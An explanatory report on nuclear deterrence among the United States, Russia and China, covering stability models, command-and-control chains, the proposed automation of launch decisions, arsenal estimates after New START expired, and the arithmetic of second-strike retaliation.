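# Nuclear deterrence among the United States, Russia and China, and the case for and against automated launch decisions

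## What makes a nuclear balance stable?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it throughout the Cold War, and the United States, Russia and China rely on it now. Each keeps warheads for land-based missiles, submarines and aircraft, and each wants its rivals to believe that an attack would bring unbearable retaliation. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), Russia's official doctrine, gives the aim as making an adversary realise "the inevitability of retaliation".

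No treaty now limits these arsenals, and missiles, sensors and computers have changed since the Cold War. Some American strategists believe that retaliation has become less certain as a result. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States may need an artificial-intelligence system that could detect an attack and direct the response itself, following choices the president had made in advance. Whether such a system would help depends on what keeps a nuclear balance stable, which strategists worked out in some detail around 1960.

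### Striking first and striking back

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy enough of an opponent's nuclear forces or command to prevent or weaken retaliation. It is a form of counterforce, which means targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities. An attack that destroyed cities but left the missiles intact would provoke retaliation. Decapitation is a first strike aimed at the leaders who could order retaliation or at their links to the forces. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack.

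The American economist Thomas Schelling made second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, central to the subject. On his account, a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's second-strike capability. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) pointed out that two countries can each be able to obliterate the other and still be in great danger, if whichever shoots first can disarm its rival. He compared this to the Old West, where a revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die. Each had an advantage in drawing first, and a man who suspected his opponent of thinking this way had even more reason to draw. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, they would no longer have this reason to hurry.

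Strategists call the resulting condition mutual vulnerability, meaning that each country's population is exposed to the other's retaliation while the retaliating weapons are safe. Schelling accepted the uncomfortable consequence that measures against surprise attack protect weapons before people. A submarine that no enemy can find makes the balance more stable, but a missile defence that shields cities may make it less so, because an attacker could hope to destroy most of the opponent's missiles on the ground and intercept the few that remained. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a critical essay on Schelling's legacy, traces the American-Soviet treaty of 1972 on missile defences partly to this reasoning.

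### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Governments use "strategic stability" loosely, sometimes to mean little more than good relations. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) argued for a narrow definition with two conditions. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a strong incentive to build more or different forces in response to the other.

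Missiles with several warheads can weaken crisis stability. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If the missile inside carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy three by using two, which gives the owner a reason to fire the missile before it is lost. If the missile carries only one, the attacker must use two warheads to destroy one. Acton recounts that the Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy proposed putting a single warhead on each American land-based missile for this reason.

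Acton's example of arms-race instability is the Soviet build-up of 1962. Until then, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had accepted a small force of long-range weapons. Early that year he learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send existing medium-range missiles to Cuba. Worry about the survival of Soviet forces also contributed to his decision to authorise a large long-range force.

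In Acton's view, crisis instability and arms-race instability both come from a state's fear that its forces would not survive an attack, and they differ mainly in how long the response takes. A state with this fear can fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. In October 1969, for example, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister Lin Biao put Chinese nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Dispersing missiles or bombers during an alert makes them harder to hit, but it can also look like preparation for an attack. Alerts also raise the risk of an unauthorised launch, particularly if leaders resort to predelegation, which gives subordinates advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.

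The link between one side's forces and the other's is looser than the Cuban case suggests. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an American national security outlet, the best-informed Cold War studies did not find a tight pattern of action and reaction, and the present Russian and Chinese build-ups have largely domestic causes. Acton thinks survivability may be an important motive for China, but says there is not enough information available to weigh it against bureaucratic motives.

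### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Crisis stability is easier to define with numbers. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments that both prefer peace could still go to war because each feared that the other might attack out of fear. In his model, each side can either wait or strike. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B.

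| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **A strikes** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best result for both. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, since 1 is better than 0.5. If A is sure that B will strike, A should strike, since 0 is better than −0.5. Between these certainties, everything turns on how likely A thinks an attack is. Call that probability *p*. The average value to A of each choice is then:

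- Waiting: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−0.5) = 1 − 1.5*p*
- Striking: (1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0 = 0.5 − 0.5*p*

Waiting and striking have equal value for A when *p* is 0.5. When *p* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and striking 0.4, so A waits. When *p* is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and striking 0.1, so A attacks even though it would prefer peace.

The threshold falls as the reward for a surprise attack rises. If *h* is the value of catching the other side unprepared and −*h* is the value of suffering such an attack, waiting is the better choice as long as *p*, the probability that the other side will attack, is less than 1 − *h*. If both countries move their missiles from exposed sites to submarines, a surprise attack destroys less and retaliation does more damage, so *h* might fall from 0.5 to 0.2, which would raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. With very exposed forces and an *h* of 0.9, a one-in-ten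 suspicion of attack would be enough to start a war.

Schelling did not assume that either government wants war. The probability in his model is the chance that a side attacks when it should not, because its leaders are irrational, because outsiders have misread what it wants or because somebody launches the force by mistake. He found that these small dangers do not multiply as each side worries about the other's worries, as he had expected them to, if the players are rational and know the probabilities. The fears add nothing below the threshold, but war is certain once either side crosses it. If B has a 0.8 chance of attacking irrationally and A only 0.2, A strikes in self-defence, and B foresees this and strikes as well.

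The spiral does appear once Schelling adds warning systems. Each side can set its system to react to weaker signals, which makes it more likely to respond in time to a real attack but also more likely to launch on a false alarm. The false-alarm risk raises the rival's chance of being attacked, so the rival has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Both can end up worse off than if both had reacted more slowly. Schelling thought a rich country might even gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He also saw that a mutual promise to react slowly would be hard to enforce, because inspectors who examine a radar cannot see how long its owner will wait to be sure.

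Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, turned the same idea into a test for new weapons. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a country's "critical risk" as the probability of enemy attack at which waiting and striking look equally good to it:

critical risk = (value of no war − value of striking first) ÷ (value of no war − value of suffering the first strike)

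With the values in the table, this comes to 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. This is lower than Schelling's 0.5 because Ellsberg assumes that a country which decides to strike always strikes first, whereas Schelling allows for both sides striking at once. The formula also separates two effects that *h* combines. If American missiles become harder to destroy, the value to Moscow of striking first might drop from 0.5 to −0.25, which would raise the Soviet critical risk to about 0.83. Ellsberg's contrary example was a proposal to place unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would barely deter one, but they would do great harm if the United States fired first. If that lowered the Soviet value of suffering a first strike from −0.5 to −1.5, the critical risk would fall to 0.2, and the added missiles would make the United States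 less safe.

Nobody can measure these values, and the figures here only illustrate the direction of each effect. Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". Acton adds that Cold War modellers concentrated on silos and missile accuracy because they could count them, and left out panic, bad advice and misperception. He also thinks a frightened state is more likely to fire a few weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike.

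A deeper problem is that governments have sometimes valued other goals above stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a July 1961 memo in which Schelling advised President Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to raise the risk and break Soviet nerve. The United States had promised to defend a city it could not hold with conventional troops, and a perfectly stable balance would have made that promise harder to believe. Acton replies to such critics that crisis stability concerns what happens once states quarrel, not why they do. It is hard to dispute the model's central result that, in a crisis, a force able to survive an attack gives both its owner and its enemy less reason to act quickly.

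### From detection to launch

Survivable weapons deter an attack only if someone can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links that detect an attack, support a decision and carry orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates that the American version has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces how a warning would travel through the American system.

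1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites spot the heat of a missile's engines almost at once. Ground stations pass the data to the American-Canadian warning command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to the Pentagon's command centre. Ground radars pick up the missiles later, in mid-flight.
2. **Assessment.** Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way. They compare two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one need not mislead them. Intelligence reports and the state of relations with the suspected attacker also count.
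3. **Decision.** Officers bring steadily more senior people into a conference until, if necessary, the president joins; in a massive surprise attack they would call the president immediately. The head of Strategic Command would probably brief the president on the strike options, which planners and lawyers have prepared in advance. The president may pick one, ask for another if time allows, or do nothing.
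4. **Transmission.** The president proves his identity with a code on a card. The Pentagon then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly of only about 150 characters, with the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Special aircraft can take over if the command centres on the ground are gone.
5. **Launch.** Crews check the message against codes from a locked safe. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people. For land-based missiles, five two-person crews share control of each squadron of 50 through a system of votes.

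The crews at the end of the chain of command confirm that a launch order is genuine, but they do not reassess whether the attack is real.

A president warned of a nuclear attack can launch on warning or ride out the attack. Launching on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before the incoming weapons land. Riding out an attack means waiting until the weapons have landed before deciding whether to retaliate. Since a long-range missile arrives in about half an hour or less, launching on warning leaves little time to think, but it saves weapons that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. Riding out an attack removes the danger of responding to a false alarm, provided that enough weapons and enough of the command system survive. In his December 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called the ability to survive perhaps the most important quality of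 a force that had to cope with false alarms and accidents.

The United States keeps the options of launching promptly and of waiting. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics want to give up prompt launch because the hurry could start a war by accident, while defenders reply that a president can always wait and that having both options strengthens deterrence. Russia's doctrine lists "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against its territory or its allies among the conditions for nuclear use, which permits launch before impact. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* explains that China built its system to ride out an attack, and that when its leaders had to choose between survivable missiles and strict control over them, they chose control. That posture is changing. Erickson (2025), summarising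 a report on China's forces, describes an "Early-Warning Counterstrike" posture, China's version of launch on warning.

### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. A 1948 policy paper first stated this, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but in practice, doubts about legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

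Russian doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons and calls for centralised command over their use. It names no one to decide in his place.

There is less public evidence about China. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that oversees the armed forces, has directly commanded the country's missile forces since 1967. A study by a US Air Force think tank, reported by The Washington Times (2024), concluded that Xi Jinping, the Commission's chairman, holds ultimate launch authority and that China's regional commands probably have no part in the decision. This does not settle whether Xi formally needs the Commission's consent. That question may matter less now, because purges had reduced the Commission from seven members to Xi and one general by May 2026, according to AFP's *China issues new rules to keep senior military officials in check* (2026).

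### A scale of automation

Machines can be used at any point in the chain, and "automation" covers very different arrangements. These fall into four levels, depending on what a person still has to do.

| Level | What the machine does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts sensor data and flags possible attacks | Judges the warning, chooses a response and orders it |
| 2 | Recommends a response | Accepts or rejects the advice and gives any order |
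| 3 | Launches unless a person objects | Can stop the launch before a deadline |
| 4 | Launches with no person involved | Sets the rules beforehand |

Level 1 is already in use. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes American early warning as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting what the sensors find. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Level 2 would add a suggested course of action. Lowther and McGiffin thought artificial intelligence best suited to detecting an attack and identifying which planned option met preset criteria. Both levels are decision support, meaning automated analysis or advice that informs a human decision without making it.

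Level 2 keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take a positive action before nuclear weapons are used. At level 3 the system launches by default unless someone vetoes it, so the launch goes ahead even if the leader is dead, cut off or still undecided at the deadline. Level 4 removes the veto, and Lowther and McGiffin's full proposal belongs there, since the president would approve a set of responses ahead of time and the system would detect the attack, select a response and direct it.

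A dead hand is a system that enables or orders retaliation if leaders are dead, cut off or too slow. Its place on the scale depends on its design. Some designs also need a person to switch them on first, as the Soviet Perimeter system did, so one label may not fit the same system in both peacetime and a crisis.

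## What limits remain on American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces?

No treaty has limited the size of the American and Russian nuclear forces since the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) expired on 5 February 2026. China has never accepted a ceiling on its own. Each government now restrains its arsenal by political choice, which it can reverse without notice. The time needed to build and load warheads also limits how quickly the arsenals can grow. A US defence act signed in December 2025 sets a permanent minimum for part of the American force, requiring the Air Force to deploy at least 400 land-based missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*.

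### The arsenals in 2026

The most detailed public estimates come from the Nuclear Notebook, a series that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The table takes its warhead estimates from the latest editions on the three countries, *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Its launcher counts come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The stockpile is every warhead the armed forces hold for possible use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with nuclear-capable aircraft.

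| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stockpile** | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| **Deployed warheads** | 1,770 | 1,796 | perhaps 34 |
| **Retired, awaiting dismantlement** | 1,342 | 1,020 | none listed |
| **Land-based intercontinental missiles** | 400 | 324 | 475 launchers, many perhaps empty |
| **Missile submarines** | 14, with up to 280 missiles | 13, with up to 208 missiles | 6, with up to 72 missiles |
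| **Nuclear-capable long-range bombers** | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| **Shorter-range weapons** | 200 bombs | 1,794 warheads | 100 warheads on regional missiles |

The researchers' estimates for the United States have been accurate. They had estimated a stockpile of 3,708 for September 2023, and the American government declassified the total as 3,748. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command gave a figure of about 4,600 for Russia, the first such American disclosure in more than three decades.

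The Chinese figure is less certain. Kristensen and colleagues could reproduce the Pentagon's estimate of just over 600 warheads only by assigning up to 160 to China's new missile silos, so their own estimate of 620 is not fully independent of the Pentagon's. They also believe China stores nearly all its warheads away from the launchers. The 34 in the table rest partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines may carry armed missiles on patrol.

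China's arsenal is the smallest of the three and the fastest-growing. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos in three desert fields, and it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that China had probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, although they caution that it could have happened unseen. Their *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, assigns 150 warheads to the 320 silos, around half the number they expect China to put there eventually.

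In 2022 the Pentagon projected that China would have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. It has left that projection out of its last three annual reports, but still expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Both projections appear to extend the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. By SIPRI's estimates, China added about 20 warheads during 2025 and would need to add about 95 a year to reach 1,000 by the start of 2030. That is possible if China fills its silos quickly, but American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon still put the total in the low 200s.

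Plutonium also limits the growth of China's arsenal. China's existing stock might support about 1,000 warheads, and a much larger arsenal would require it to produce more. Two fast-breeder reactors under construction at Xiapu could, by some estimates, supply more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. China insists that the reactors are civilian. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

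### What New START limited

New START came into force in 2011. Its central limits, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, allowed each country:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers in total, deployed or not, which made it harder to keep spare launchers ready for a sudden expansion.

"Strategic" here means long-range, so the treaty left out shorter-range weapons. It also left out warheads in storage and counted each bomber as carrying one warhead, however many it could hold. This is why the deployed totals in the table above can exceed 1,550 without a breach. American missiles carry about 1,370 warheads. Adding one for each of about 50 deployed bombers gives about 1,420, close to the 1,419 that the United States declared in March 2023.

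Each side watched the other's forces by satellite, but satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so the treaty also required them to share information. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the two governments updated a shared database every six months and notified each other of changes in between. They also exchanged telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits in flight, for up to five test launches a year. The treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year, according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

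In one type of inspection, the inspectors chose a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the number had to remain visible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Cheating on any missile was risky because the hosts did not know which one the inspectors would pick. By the time Russia suspended its participation, the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications.

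### How the treaties ended

*Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026) counts New START as the eighth agreement on strategic arms between Washington and Moscow since 1972. Two related treaties had already ended. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build such defences. Russian leaders have long seen those defences as a future threat to their ability to retaliate, which helps explain their new missiles.

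The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, that broke the ban. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. In early 2026, debris in Ukraine showed that Russia had used the missile there.

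According to the U.S. State Department (2025), Russia began blocking New START inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission in 2022, and also stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry after President Vladimir Putin announced a suspension in February 2023. Putin wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine before Russia returned to the treaty, and wanted future talks to cover Britain and France. The United States withheld its own data in response, but the U.S. State Department (2023) stressed that the United States would keep to the treaty's central limits, as Russia also promised to do.

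It is uncertain whether Russia kept that promise exactly. Its last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. American officials later judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, without any large-scale build-up. Kristensen and colleagues think that Russia has stayed within the limits, but they estimate that its missiles carry 1,596 warheads, slightly more than 1,550. Without inspections, outside observers cannot tell whether a difference this small is a breach or an error in the estimate.

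New START allowed a single five-year extension, which Putin and President Joe Biden used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one more year after it expired, without verification. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but sent no formal reply before the deadline. On the day the treaty lapsed, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control, then rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal". Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

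American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, though American officials have denied that any agreement exists. The arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, pointed out that such an understanding would keep the treaty's numerical limits but not its definitions, so each side could decide for itself what to count. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that there was still no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is less reassuring than it would have been under New START, because satellite images can't show whether a submarine has left port with more warheads on each missile.

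The expiry in February therefore removed the legal ceilings and any duty to resume the inspections and data exchanges that had stopped years earlier. The Federation expects military planners on both sides to assume the worst about what they can no longer see. One of its researchers has proposed a partial substitute, in which countries would help each other's satellites count launchers and bombers. This could work without on-site inspections, but the number of warheads on each missile would be much harder to check.

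### How fast the forces could grow

To meet the New START limits, the United States and Russia took warheads off some of their missiles and put them in storage. Putting them back on the missiles is called uploading. Kristensen and Korda list the warheads assigned to each kind of launcher and the warheads deployed, and the difference is a rough measure of how many warheads each country could add.

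| Delivery system | American reserve | Russian reserve | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 505 | 386 | Hours to weeks |
| Submarine missiles | 925 | 224 | Months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 200 | Up to several years |
| **Total** | **1,830** | **810** | |

If both countries loaded everything, the United States would more than double its deployed strategic force and Russia would expand its own by about 45 per cent. Other estimates for Russia are higher. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that Russia's land-based missiles could take about 400 more warheads, twice the number in the table, and the notebook on Russian forces puts the possible overall increase at up to 60 per cent.

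Neither country is likely to go that far. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and can hold eight, but planners also want the option of small strikes, which a submarine full of eight-warhead missiles could not provide. The Federation therefore considers an increase of 400 to 500 warheads across the submarine fleet more realistic. The submarines would have to return to port in turn to load them. The navy could also reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each submarine to comply with New START, and Congress has provided $62 million for this.

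About half of the 400 American land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, raising the total to 800 warheads. Some of these missiles would first need a new payload bus, the stage that releases warheads towards separate targets, according to TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. The change would also reverse the Obama administration's policy of one warhead per silo. Bombers are the quickest to arm because hundreds of their weapons are already stored at their bases, but live weapons are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attack once loaded on aircraft.

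Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told the Senate in February 2026 that the United States should accept Putin's offer. She feared having to deal with China's build-up while "facing a rapid Russian upload campaign", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Her concern must be speed, since the American reserve is more than twice as large as the Russian one. The Trump administration has kept open the option of expanding American forces. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* quotes Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as saying that the United States could expand and diversify its forces "if directed by the President".

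China, by contrast, has more launchers than warheads. It could quickly deploy more warheads by moving them from storage to missiles, but to enlarge its stockpile it would have to produce more. Kristensen and colleagues also doubt that Xi Jinping would readily hand warheads to the missile force after purging so many of its commanders.

### The dispute over nuclear tests

North Korea is the only country known to have conducted a nuclear test explosion since the 1990s. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all such explosions but has never entered into force. The United States and China signed it but have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

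In February 2026 DiNanno accused China of conducting a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert, and of preparing for tests equivalent to hundreds of tons of explosive. A Chinese ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless". The treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two small seismic events near the site that day, but both were far too small for it to identify a nuclear explosion with confidence. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring centre, could not rule out a small natural earthquake.

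American officials say that China muffled the shock by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. This would explain the weak signals, but it also makes the claim hard to check, and the American government has released no further evidence. Satellite images show new buildings, drill rigs and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. The construction is consistent with preparations for testing, but does not prove that China plans an explosion.

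American policy on nuclear testing is unclear. In October 2025 Trump said several times that he wanted to resume testing, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, backed him. Vice Admiral Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead Strategic Command, told senators that Trump probably did not mean explosive tests, but Trump did not confirm this.

Nuclear testing matters to the size and makeup of the arsenals because a country would probably need to test a significantly different warhead design. China can expand its arsenal without new tests by reusing designs it tested before the 1990s moratorium. American and Chinese officials met quietly during 2026 to discuss the allegation, which is more contact than they have had on limiting their forces.

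### Whether a treaty should include China

The American case for a three-way agreement rests on the claim that a treaty with Russia alone is out of date. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". Schneider (2026) quotes him in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, which defends Trump's decision to let the treaty lapse. The paper also quotes DiNanno's view that limits signed in 2010 "are no longer relevant". American nuclear guidance from 2024 requires the armed forces to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time. On this reasoning, a limit shared only with Russia would constrain the United States while China kept expanding its arsenal. DiNanno also wants an agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, because he considers Russia's lead in shorter-range ones an "intolerable disadvantage".

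China replies that its arsenal is far smaller and that the United States and Russia have a "special and primary" responsibility to cut first. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China declined to continue the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

The figures support China's point about size, and Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that its expansion will bring parity with the United States. The figures also make a three-way limit hard to design, because a ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrict a country that deploys perhaps 34. An equal ceiling low enough to restrict China would require the deep American and Russian cuts that Beijing demands. In the short run the United States would gain mainly information about Chinese forces, and a country with a smaller force gives up more by revealing where its weapons are.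 The Federation suggests that Washington might have to offer something in return, such as limits on the space-based parts of Golden Dome, its planned missile shield.

China's rapid nuclear buildup is a fair reason for American concern, but it does not mean that limits with Russia had to wait. Trump said in January 2026 that he would make a deal with Russia without China, although his officials have since pressed for multilateral talks. Russia has responded to the demand for China's inclusion by demanding that Britain and France take part too. Their combined stockpile is about 515 warheads, somewhat smaller than China's.

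### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, at the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and said they were committed to strategic stability.

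The declaration contains no limits on arsenals, no steps towards them and no plan for managing nuclear risks, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no date for the dialogue and did not mention the wars in Ukraine and Iran. The declaration also covers United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials in international courts. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails for artificial intelligence, on which governments have made separate pledges.

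Trump rated the meeting 12 on a scale of zero to ten. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of a "new paradigm" for relations among the powers and said officials would keep in touch at working level. But Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

Two hints of movement on arms control emerged, though both are thin evidence of a new Chinese position. In a speech, Xi called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons, as China long has, but he did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts. That morning Trump, describing a private conversation, had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000. Such a cut would leave an American stockpile of about 1,700, still nearly three times the size of China's.

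Critics in the West saw little gain. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought Putin had won credibility and Trump only a photo opportunity. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence about nuclear war but found the rest "woefully insufficient" in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Today, 2026). The three countries, with Britain and France, had endorsed the same sentence in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, and had also committed then to work towards disarmament. The five have held regular talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without reaching any arms control agreement.

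Kimball wants the five to freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to load more warheads on existing missiles and bombers while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. These limits would largely continue what Washington and Moscow already appear to be doing. They would restrict China much more, since it would have to stop with about half the warheads its new silos are expected to hold.

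## Could each country still retaliate after a first strike?

A country's power to retaliate depends on more than the size of its arsenal. A first strike would destroy some warheads in their silos and at their bases. Some surviving crews might never receive an order, and defences might stop some of the missiles that the others launched. A short formula separates these losses:

delivered retaliation = warheads × share surviving × share receiving a launch order × share penetrating defences

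Claims that deterrence is weakening usually concern a fall in one of these shares, which can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the force.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 900 warheads on submarines, 400 in silos and 200 on bombers that are not on alert. This force loosely resembles the American one, but every input is an assumption chosen to show the arithmetic. In a surprise attack, two thirds of the submarine warheads survive because their boats are at sea, 10 per cent of the silo warheads survive, and none of the bomber warheads do. That leaves 600 + 40 = 640 warheads. If 90 per cent of these receive a launch order and 90 per cent of those get past the enemy's defences, about 518 arrive.

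The table shows the formula's results for a force of 300 warheads as these assumptions vary. In every row, 90 per cent of the warheads launched penetrate the defences.

| Assumed case | Survive | Receive an order | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 warheads, as described above | 640 | 576 | 518 |
| Same force, but only 1% of silo warheads survive | 604 | 544 | 489 |
| Same force, but only 10% of survivors receive an order | 640 | 64 | 58 |
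| 300 warheads, 20% survive, 90% receive an order | 60 | 54 | 49 |
| 300 warheads, 5% survive, 90% receive an order | 15 | 13 or 14 | 12 |

If the larger force loses nearly all its silos, it delivers only 29 fewer warheads, because its submarines carry out most of the retaliation. A failure of command that lets launch orders reach only a tenth of the surviving warheads reduces retaliation far more, by almost nine tenths, even though the enemy has destroyed no more weapons.

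Daryl Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, linked growing threats to command systems with instability between nuclear powers. New satellites may reduce the danger. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that large constellations in low orbit could back up or replace the few big satellites that now carry warnings and orders. With 30,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth, and an attacker would have to destroy a great many of them to cut the link.

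Small forces have much less to spare. For the 300-warhead force, a drop in survival from 20 to 5 per cent cuts its retaliation by three quarters, to about 12 warheads. The larger force could lose the same share and still deliver about 130.

An attacker would be unwise to rely on averages like these. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of ten mobile launchers. On average one launcher survives, but the chance of destroying all ten is only about 35 per cent, if the outcomes are independent. How many warheads must arrive to deter an attack is a political judgement and cannot be calculated from the formula. Bowen (2026), in *Restrain and Hedge*, thinks the prospect of several warheads on American cities could well deter a US president from deliberately launching a nuclear strike.

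### Two large nuclear opponents

For decades, American planners often treated China as a "lesser included" case. They assumed that a force large enough to deter Russia would also deter China. An analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concludes that this assumption no longer holds. Marco Rubio's warning about two nuclear peers dates back to at least 2021. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, gave the Senate the same warning that year, according to *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (Mount, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025).

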